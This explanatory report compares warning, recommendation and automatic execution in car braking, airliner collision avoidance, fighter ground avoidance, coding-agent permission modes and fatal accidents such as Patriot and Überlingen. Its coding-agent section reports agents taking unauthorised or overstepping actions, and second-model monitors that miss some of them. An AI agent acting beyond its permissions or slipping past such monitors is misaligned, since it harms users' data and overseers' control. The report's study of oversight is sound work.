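Systems that intervene also reduce insurance claims more than systems that warn, according to Matt Moore of the Highway Loss Data Institute, an IIHS affiliate, in IIHS's *Evidence mounts for effectiveness of rear autobrake*. Claims tend to fall less than police-reported rear-end crashes, presumably because claims cover many kinds of crash that front braking can't prevent. PARTS cites insurance studies in which some assistance systems reduced claims for injuries to other people by up to 24%.

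IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes the institute's latest study, which compared bundles of features on Mazdas from 2015 to 2023. According to CollisionWeek, the bundles cut claims by up to 39%, but the average claim became more expensive because sensors are costly to replace and the cars had fewer cheap, low-speed crashes. The 39% also includes the effect of features such as lane-departure prevention, so it does not show the effect of automatic braking alone.

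Large trucks are an exception to the pattern. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that Eric Teoh of the IIHS studied about 2,000 crashes over more than two billion miles and found that rear-end crashes fell by 44% with a warning and 41% with automatic braking. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* explains that he compared trucks from the same carriers, so the drivers and their working conditions should have been more alike than in the car studies. Professional drivers may respond to warnings so reliably that automatic braking prevents few additional crashes. The three-point difference is too small to show that warnings work better, but the result suggests that the advantage of direct execution depends on who receives the warning.

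The benefit of acting for the driver also depends on the hazard. For crashes in which a car leaves the road without hitting another vehicle, PARTS found no significant benefit from a lane-departure warning alone, and 5.3% fewer crashes if the car could also steer itself back. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by 8.5%. Acting for the driver therefore doesn't guarantee a large benefit. Aukema and colleagues also cite evidence that drivers switch lane systems off about half the time. The crash studies record only whether a car left the factory with the equipment, so low use lowers the estimated benefit.

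### False braking and the United States rule

Needless hard braking can cause a crash, while a needless warning annoys the driver, so the threshold for braking should be higher. Suppose the harm is 99 for a missed collision, 1 for a needless warning and 11 for needless braking. By the formula from decision theory, the car should warn when the probability of a collision exceeds 1 / (1 + 99) = 1%, and brake when it exceeds 11 / (11 + 99) = 10%. A system that warns first and brakes later can use both thresholds.

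Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truck drivers have complained of false braking set off by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a curve. In May 2023, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints. Some of the trucks had stopped completely in a traffic lane with nothing in front of them. Complaints show that false braking happens, but not how often, because they leave out the miles driven without it and the events drivers never reported.

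In May 2024, NHTSA issued a rule requiring new light vehicles to have collision warning and automatic braking, including for pedestrians, from 1 September 2029. The systems must work at speeds of up to 90 mph. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031 for major manufacturers and a year later for small ones. The proposal is still open to public comment, although the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins, notes that the 2029 deadline remains in force unless the agency adopts the proposal. A court challenge to the rule is on hold.

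NHTSA wants to delay a stricter standard for automatic emergency braking because, in preliminary tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. It has also asked for data on false braking and its dangers. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Neither side is arguing for a return to warnings, since almost all new cars already brake automatically.

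### How TCAS moves from information to action

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on airliners can use all three formats in a single encounter:

1. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how long it will be until they are closest. Two aircraft that are 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, for example, have 40 seconds.
2. If the time is getting short, it gives a *traffic advisory*. A voice announces "traffic", and the display shows where the other aircraft is. This is an information display, which gives the pilots time to look for the aircraft and prepare.
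3. If the danger continues, it gives a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb" or "descend", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. This is a recommendation, although pilots have orders to follow it. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends.
4. On most aircraft, the pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand. On some, the autopilot flies it, which is direct execution.

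TCAS is designed for a pilot who reacts within five seconds and then accelerates up or down at a quarter of g. Reaching a typical climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute takes about three more seconds. If the alert comes 25 seconds before the two aircraft pass, a pilot who reacts in five seconds will have moved the aircraft about 460 feet vertically by the time they pass, and a pilot who takes ten seconds will have moved it only about 335 feet.

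Actual responses are often worse than this. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* used radar data from nine million flight hours in European airspace to assess how pilots responded to resolution advisories. Pilots correctly followed only 38% of them, and in 58% of cases they flew in the opposite direction or did not follow the advisory. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the international federations of controllers and pilots, puts the share who flew in the opposite direction at 34%.

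Slow reactions explain only some of the errors. Drozdowski and Michalski still classed almost a third of responses as incorrect twelve seconds after the advisory, when a pilot who responded as TCAS assumes would have been at the right climb rate for about four seconds. Compliance was even poorer with commands to climb or descend. According to FlightGlobal, it never exceeded 30%, however long the commands lasted. About half of the pilots did not climb or descend fast enough, even with a generous margin, and up to 22% flew in the opposite direction.

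These figures measure how accurately pilots flew the recommended manoeuvre, not how often they came close to a collision. A climb weaker than the advisory required counts as not following it, but might still be enough to avoid a collision. Pilots may also have seen the other aircraft and judged it safely clear. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation that carried out the study, did not investigate pilots' reasons and, as FlightGlobal reports, admitted that the study was poorly suited to measuring the effect on safety. Such errors can still be fatal, as in the 2002 Überlingen collision, when one crew descended despite a command to climb.

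Despite the low compliance, TCAS reduces the risk of mid-air collisions by a factor of about five, and by more if pilots comply better, according to an estimate in Blajev and Drozdowski's *TCAS RA not followed*. One likely reason is that a correct response by either aircraft can be enough to prevent a collision. If each crew independently had a 38% chance of responding correctly, at least one would do so in 1 − 0.62² = 62% of encounters, although the other crew could cancel the benefit by responding in the wrong direction.

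Operators can also set a system to warn without recommending an action. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports that about 50 aircraft a day flew with TCAS set to give only traffic advisories, for longer than the rules allow. Their crews received information about nearby aircraft but no command to climb or descend. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) conclude that TCAS does not provide the intended protection in this mode.

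### When the autopilot flies the manoeuvre

Airbus developed a mode that connects TCAS to the autopilot. The autopilot flies the resolution advisory if it is on; otherwise, the display guides the pilot through the manoeuvre. 50SKYSHADES's *Risks From In-Flight Pilot Error Persist* reports that Airbus fitted its A380 and A350 with the automatic version partly because it feared pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly.

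To support the automatic mode, Airbus cites a Eurocontrol finding that pilots fail to follow more than 40% of advisories correctly. Drozdowski and Michalski's figures imply a higher failure rate, perhaps because the studies or definitions differ. Both rates leave plenty of room for improvement, but they don't measure how well the automatic mode performs in service. To find that out, researchers would have to compare similar encounters in the same types of aircraft, some flown by the autopilot and others by pilots.

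The automatic mode should at least remove the delay and the errors in climb rate. It can't correct a bad advisory, and pilots still have to notice problems and take over. Airbus also offers a function that prevents some unnecessary advisories in crowded airspace by changing how the aircraft approaches its assigned altitude. This may help pilots too, because people have less reason to doubt commands that are rarely unnecessary.

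### How the F-16 avoids the ground

A warning can't help a pilot who has lost consciousness, which can happen in a fighter when a hard turn drains blood from the brain. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began to introduce in 2014, takes control in this situation and also protects conscious pilots who are distracted or disoriented.

The system uses the aircraft's position, speed and direction, along with a stored terrain map, to check repeatedly whether the aircraft can still avoid the ground. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover immediately, by rolling its wings level and then pulling up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity). When that path would barely clear the ground, including a safety margin, the system carries out the recovery.

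A simplified calculation shows how late it can act. An F-16 diving at 250 metres per second at an angle of 30 degrees loses 125 metres of height every second.

- If rolling level takes one second, the aircraft loses 125 metres before it starts to pull up.
- At 5 g, about 4 g is available to curve the path upwards, because gravity cancels the rest. The path then has a radius of 250² / (4 × 9.81), or about 1,590 metres, and the aircraft loses another 1,590 × (1 − cos 30°) = 213 metres.
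- The recovery needs about 340 metres in total, plus the safety margin.

A warning would have to come earlier than the automatic system's intervention to give the pilot time to react. If reacting takes two seconds, the warning would have to sound at about 590 metres. A pilot who dived deliberately and planned to pull up at 450 metres would get a false alarm, but would not trigger the automatic system. Fighter pilots often fly fast and close to the ground, so a system that intervened earlier would disrupt their work, and they might switch it off.

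In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, but an automatic system had to pull the aircraft up. By 2019, official accounts credited the system with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft, and the total has risen since.

### What favours execution

The table lists the main features of the three hazards. The times are typical values, and the time for cars depends heavily on speed.

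| System | Time left when it acts | Actions it can take | Cost of acting needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | A second or two | Brake | Sudden braking in traffic |
| TCAS with autopilot | About 15 to 35 seconds | Climb, descend or limit vertical speed | A departure from the assigned altitude |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Almost none | Level the wings and pull up | An interrupted manoeuvre |

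Pilots have enough time to follow a TCAS resolution advisory, but many still fly it incorrectly. They seldom receive one, so they get little practice outside the simulator. Lack of time is the most obvious reason to let a machine execute an emergency action, but lack of practice may be another, even when people have several seconds to respond.

An automatic braking system also has few actions to choose from. When a car is about to hit a stopped vehicle, braking is almost always better than not braking, whereas a pilot with ice on the aircraft has to choose between opposite recovery maneuvers. TCAS is closer to the icing case because executing its command is safe only if the direction is right. Climbing instead of descending can cause a collision.

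False activations need to do little harm and also be rare. Imminent crashes are far rarer than the threats in the baggage-scanner example, so false activations can easily outnumber real ones. If a car makes 100,000 ordinary approaches for each one that would end in a crash, a system that wrongly brakes during one in every 10,000 ordinary approaches would brake needlessly ten times for each crash it could prevent. The F-16 system reduces this problem by waiting until there is almost no room left for normal manoeuvres.

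Finally, these machines act briefly and leave the operator in a fairly stable situation, with a slowed car or a climbing aircraft, so the operator doesn't have to take over a complicated task halfway through. Drivers also still brake for themselves in ordinary traffic, so they keep practising the skill, unlike the operators in the life-support experiment whose system carried out actions once they approved them.

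### Counting accidents that did not happen

Rear-end crashes are common enough for researchers to compare their rates in cars with and without automatic braking. If drivers pay less attention because they expect the car to brake, any resulting crashes raise the rate for equipped cars. Researchers can't tell from this comparison which drivers automatic braking saved, and they may miss harm to people in other vehicles.

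F-16 crashes are too rare for a precise comparison of this kind, so officials examine individual activations and decide whether the aircraft would otherwise have hit the ground. These judgements are more convincing because the system acts at the last moment, when a conscious pilot would have had very little time left to recover. In cars, many drivers might have braked or steered away in time without automatic braking, so counting every activation as a prevented crash would exaggerate the benefit. A count of aircraft saved also leaves out any accidents that the system caused or that happened because pilots relied on it.

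Mid-air collisions are rarer still. If a region averaged one every ten years without TCAS and one every 50 years with it, the probability of going 20 years without a collision would be about 67% with TCAS and about 14% without it. Researchers therefore rely heavily on simulated encounters to estimate how much TCAS reduces risk, and their estimates depend on how they assume pilots will respond. A simulation that assumes every pilot reacts correctly within five seconds would overstate the protection TCAS provides when pilots fly the manoeuvre, and understate how much an autopilot could add.

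## Software agents that propose, ask for approval or act

A software agent may work for an hour, whereas an automatic brake has a second or two to take a single action. The agent can also do almost anything its user could do on the same computer, such as editing files, installing programs, sending messages or deleting data. Some of these actions are harmless and others are irreversible, so a single format rarely suits a whole task. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run programs for software developers. Two of the most widely used are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

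### How coding agents hand over decisions

A coding agent can switch formats within a task. It may start by presenting a plan, which recommends many actions at once. During the work, it may ask for permission before a particular action, which is execution on approval, or act without asking within set limits. A common limit is a *sandbox*, a restricted part of the computer. The agent needs permission to access anything outside it.

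The next table is based on the accounts in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

| Setting | What runs without review | Who reviews the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual approval | Reading and searching files | The user |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Reading and searching files, editing files in the project | A second AI model |
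| Claude Code, permissions bypassed | Everything | Nobody |
| Codex, default mode | Reading files, editing in a chosen folder, running local commands in the sandbox | The user |
| Codex, Auto-review | The same as in default mode | A second AI model |
| Codex, Full Access | Everything | Nobody |

Users can also loosen these settings while they work. In Codex, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Turning on the second model changes only who answers the agent's requests, not the sandbox, according to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*.

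When the second model refuses an action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code prompts the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. These limits matter because agents sometimes take unauthorised actions, as Anthropic found in internal tests of its models.

Manual approval used to be the default in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user had already chosen another default. In October, the company said it would extend this to most of its other apps.

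### How much users let agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data on the company's own product, Claude Code. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with around 750 sessions. These figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, when manual approval was still the default, so they are not comparable with figures measured since August 2026.

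Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic interprets these findings as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

Other explanations are possible. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are an unusual group and may have worked this way from the start. They may also set longer tasks, which leave more time to interrupt each turn. And an interruption is not necessarily a safety check. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions categorized by Claude, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

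The agent also returns decisions to the user, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of the cases where it stopped by itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches, which is closer to listing options than to recommending one. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

### What an approval rate can't show

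Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. It had earlier reported 93% in its account of auto mode. The company argues that such a high rate suggests many people approve requests without reading them, although it accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

A user's approval rate depends mostly on how many requests should be approved, and only slightly on how well the user checks them. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A user who reads every request and refuses only those five approves 99.5%, while one who approves everything without reading approves 100%. A user who approves 97% might have refused 30 harmless requests and approved all five dangerous ones.

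Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, so they evidently don't approve everything by reflex. But a plan is much easier to disagree with than a command. Users may reject a plan because it uses the wrong method or leaves something out, so the rejection rate isn't evidence that they are better at spotting danger in plans than in commands.

Users' settings are somewhat better evidence that people find the requests tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without an approval request. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed altogether.

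Trębacz and colleagues report that the second model in OpenAI's Codex approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of internal work from March 2026. Users had already approved every request in the sample, so the figure measures how often the model's decision matched theirs. If users approved some of those requests carelessly, matching their decisions was a mistake.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

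To test whether people check permission requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research firm, work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands. The four counts in the table are derived from Anthropic's published totals.

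| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. A tester and auto mode together would have caught 943, only six more than auto mode alone.

Tiredness explains only part of the poor result. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so they missed most of them even when fresh. Some may not have understood the commands. Others may have had little reason to care, because the files weren't theirs and a mistake wouldn't have harmed them. A developer whose own database was at risk might do considerably better. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless requests in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer can catch more dangerous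 commands just by refusing more requests overall.

In the company's second comparison, a model graded real work sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This doesn't establish that auto mode causes less harm, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto sessions, the percentages would mean about six harmful sessions per 10,000 in manual mode and seven in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates needed to make this comparison.

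### Letting a second model do the reviewing

A second model reduces the number of decisions that reach the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

1. The agent carries out 9,280 of them within the sandbox, without review.
2. The other 720 go to the second model, which approves 713 and refuses 7.
3. After four of the refusals, the agent finds a safer way to continue.
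4. After the other three, it stops and asks the user.

The user therefore answers three requests instead of 720. This resembles designs in which a machine decides the cases it is sure about and refers the rest to a person, except that here a person never sees most of the refusals.

Anthropic's version uses two checks, which illustrate the trade-off in choosing a threshold. A fast check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one reviews only what the first flags. Anthropic tested them on 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

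| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

If one action in 1,000 oversteps, the slower check prevents roughly 800 needless refusals for each additional overstepping action it lets through. That is worthwhile if the typical error is an unwanted change that the user can reverse, but not if it is the deletion of a company's only copy of its data.

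With only 52 cases, the true share of missed actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up" has not necessarily agreed to a permanent deletion.

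The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these because a persuasive justification could lead the model to approve something it should refuse. Seeing the system's reasoning similarly made the students who chose between uninhabited vehicles more inclined to agree with it.

OpenAI's second model caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. This figure can't be compared with Anthropic's because the companies used different cases. Both companies warn against treating this kind of review as a guarantee, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems.

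Outside evidence is thinner. Anthropic paid for some tests by other firms, but it chose what to commission and publish. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions constantly, but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about attacks. One independent stress test, by Ji and colleagues, found that an automated permission system missed some actions that went beyond the user's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, according to Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

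### Approving everything, some things or by rule

Yan's experiment, which no company funded, compared three ways of controlling an agent. The 113 participants had no software background. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which the agent proposed 18 actions for errands such as answering email and arranging an airport trip. Eleven actions were necessary, and seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the errands.

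One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let eight necessary actions through and referred to the participants the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model refers some | User's own rules |
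|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Referring fewer actions to people saved time but didn't improve their judgement. With the model's help, they spent about 12 seconds on each request instead of 8, yet blocked slightly fewer overreaching actions. That six-point difference is well within the margin of error. A session of 18 requests is also too short for fatigue to matter much, so sending people fewer requests may still help over a full working day.

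The users' own rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because they usually left the decision to the user. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan can't explain why they approved more than the other groups. People who have already set rules may feel protected and look less closely.

Some of these approvals may not have been errors. Most people in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers might welcome. Yan therefore asked participants beforehand what the assistant should be free to do. In 56 cases, the rule required the assistant to ask before taking an action that the participant had earlier said it should never take. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

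The experiment also illustrates how an overall approval rate depends on the mix of requests as well as on how people judge them. People who reviewed every action allowed 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the overreaching ones, for an overall approval rate of 73%. If only one request in 100 had been overreaching, the same behaviour would have produced an overall rate of about 94%.

Professional developers also seem to make little use of standing instructions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of 17 developers, found that they controlled agents mainly through the prompt for each task, although experienced ones thought standing instructions improved the results. Yan suggests replacing some approval requests for reversible actions with a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This would be execution with veto, but the experiment didn't test it. *Securing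 Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes matching the format to the possible harm. Low-risk steps would be logged and checked later, while payments, deletions and similar actions would need a preview or explicit approval.

### Reviewing the plan or each step

A user who reviews a plan makes one decision about the whole task before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review separately from the review of individual steps. The 248 participants used an agent for six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some could edit the agent's plan, and others had to use it unchanged. The agent then either carried out the plan automatically or waited at every step for the user to approve or change the action. The table gives the share of tasks that ended with the correct result.

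| | Automatic execution | Review of each step |
|---|---|---|
| Plan used as it stood | 54% | 53% |
| User could edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

Letting people edit the agent's plan or review each step had no consistent effect, because the benefits on some tasks offset the harm on others. For a currency exchange, the plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody got the right result with the original plan, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. For setting an alarm, the plan was already correct, and letting people edit it lowered success under automatic execution from 95% to 75%. Reviewing each step helped most with a trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent often picked the wrong itinerary. Among people using the original plan, it raised success from 6% to 23%.

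People were also poor at recognising a flawed plan. For the three tasks with imperfect plans, at most 27% of any group correctly distrusted them. The plans looked plausible, which He and colleagues think misled people. A high rejection rate, like the 39% in Claude Code, therefore does not prove that users reject the right plans.

Participants who reviewed both the plan and the steps reported a higher workload and were paid for ten minutes beyond the expected 30. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model in 2025. Newer agents make fewer mistakes on such tasks, so users have less to correct and are more likely to spoil correct work when they intervene. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice.

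Supervising an agent can help people avoid manipulative website designs, but it also divides their attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to steer visitors towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the design when they supervised an agent. They often avoided it by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, which left the work undone. They also concentrated on the agent's path and paid less attention to the rest of the page. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions as a result.

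How an agent presents information may also matter, since most use conversational text. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared a conversational assistant with a dashboard of charts and tables among 134 industrial decision-makers. The assistant lowered workload overall and saved time on simpler tasks, but both advantages shrank as tasks became more complex, and neither format was consistently more accurate. The experiment tested only information displays, not recommendations or execution, but it suggests that a long plan may need a layout that people can scan and compare.

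### Thinking one has checked

In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of software practitioners said they paid close attention to permissions. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. These figures come from different people in different circumstances, and the first measures reported attention while the second measures detection. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with defects planted in an agent's code, distinguishes three kinds of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly did to check it, such as reading the code or running extra tests. *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the defect.

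The survey measures the first of these, and the planted command measures the third. An approval rate measures none of them, because a click on "approve" looks the same whether or not the user has read the request. A record of careful checking does not guarantee a good decision either, as the life-support experiment showed.

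## Accident investigations: Patriot, Überlingen and the Boeing 737 MAX

When an automated decision ends in deaths, investigators reconstruct what the operators saw, heard and did, often to the second. Their reports give far more detail than a log of approvals or a table of crash rates, but they cover only the occasions that went badly. This section covers the mistaken shootdowns of two aircraft by American Patriot missiles in 2003, the collision of two airliners over Überlingen in 2002, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

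### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is a ground-based system that uses radar to track aircraft and missiles, classifies them and launches interceptor missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, crews see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. This is an information display, and no official account mentions a probability beside the icon.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it (execution on approval). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (execution with veto). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley writes that the Army originally told crews not to use the automatic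 mode. The Army changed this policy in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement.

### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Patriot sent a coded query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

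The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) states that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The figures may be measured from different moments, such as when the track first appeared and when the crew had to commit.

The symbol worked much like a recommendation to fire, although formally it only described the situation and left the choice to the crew. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that they had followed existing procedures and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*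 (2004).

The symbol was weaker evidence than it looked. The British inquiry found that Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not only the threat from Iraq, and an ordinary descent met them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave its crew no warning. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode, although the Tornado's equipment might not have answered in that mode either if it had no power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's path changed.

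The weight the crew should have given the missing reply depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to answer. Assuming missiles never answer, silence multiplies the odds that the target is a missile by 20 if 5% of friendly aircraft fail to answer, and by 5 if 20% fail. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that the identification system had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. A crew trained to trust the equipment would have given the silence too much weight.

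### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

In Hawley's account, radar interference then caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, which the interceptor destroyed, killing the pilot.

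The standby setting was meant to return the decision to fire to people, but it did so only if they remembered, during an apparent attack, that switching to "ready" would now cause the system to fire.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the official findings differently. According to Central Command's summary, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. The accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire. The summary may call it a launch order because the order led to a launch.

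The summary also describes how each report made the others more convincing. But if the same interference or software flaw misled both batteries, the second report should have added very little evidence.

### What the Army had taught its crews

Hawley traced both losses to decisions made years before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the Army did not account for this in training or procedures. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army's staffing practices tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to keep track of the airspace had atrophied. This evidence is less controlled than the life-support experiment,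 which found only weak signs of lost skill after a few hours of automation, but it is a useful indication of how skills may decline over years.

Hawley had a stake in this conclusion because he had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the Defense Science Board independently criticised the largely automatic protocol, which suited heavy missile attacks better than the war in Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, or about one for every 4,500 sorties. If Patriot had mistaken one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have raised about as many false alarms as true ones.

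The Board recommended more operator control, but this helps only if crews know when to use it. In a later test of revised software, Hawley saw the same kinds of mistaken engagement recur. By 2017, the Army was teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications, but had not made their training much longer. The Air Force had also taken over the authority to fire, a safeguard that Hawley considers too slow for many ballistic missiles.

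### Überlingen: two commands

The Patriot crews trusted an automated system that was wrong, whereas one flight crew over Überlingen disregarded a correct automated command on the night of 1 July 2002.

A Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that first announces nearby traffic and then commands a climb or descent. The times below come from the official German report, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

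| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces "traffic" | TCAS announces "traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | – |
| 21:34:56 | Crew begins to descend; TCAS commands "climb" | TCAS commands "descend", and the crew complies about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | Descending |
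| 21:35:10 | Descending | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands a faster climb | Descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

Three seconds after the TCAS command to climb, the Tupolev's copilot pointed it out, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the control column, then pushed it forward again after the controller repeated the instruction to descend. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS command, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

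The controller didn't know that TCAS had issued any commands. He was working alone, moving between two screens about ten feet apart to handle a delayed arrival. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and the main telephone system. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller was busy on the other frequency. Controllers in Karlsruhe could see the danger and tried three times to call him.

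The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS. They would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the same source. Under TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. The controller intended the Boeing to stay level while the Tupolev descended. The Tupolev had lost about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed that far below a level Boeing.

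### Which command takes priority

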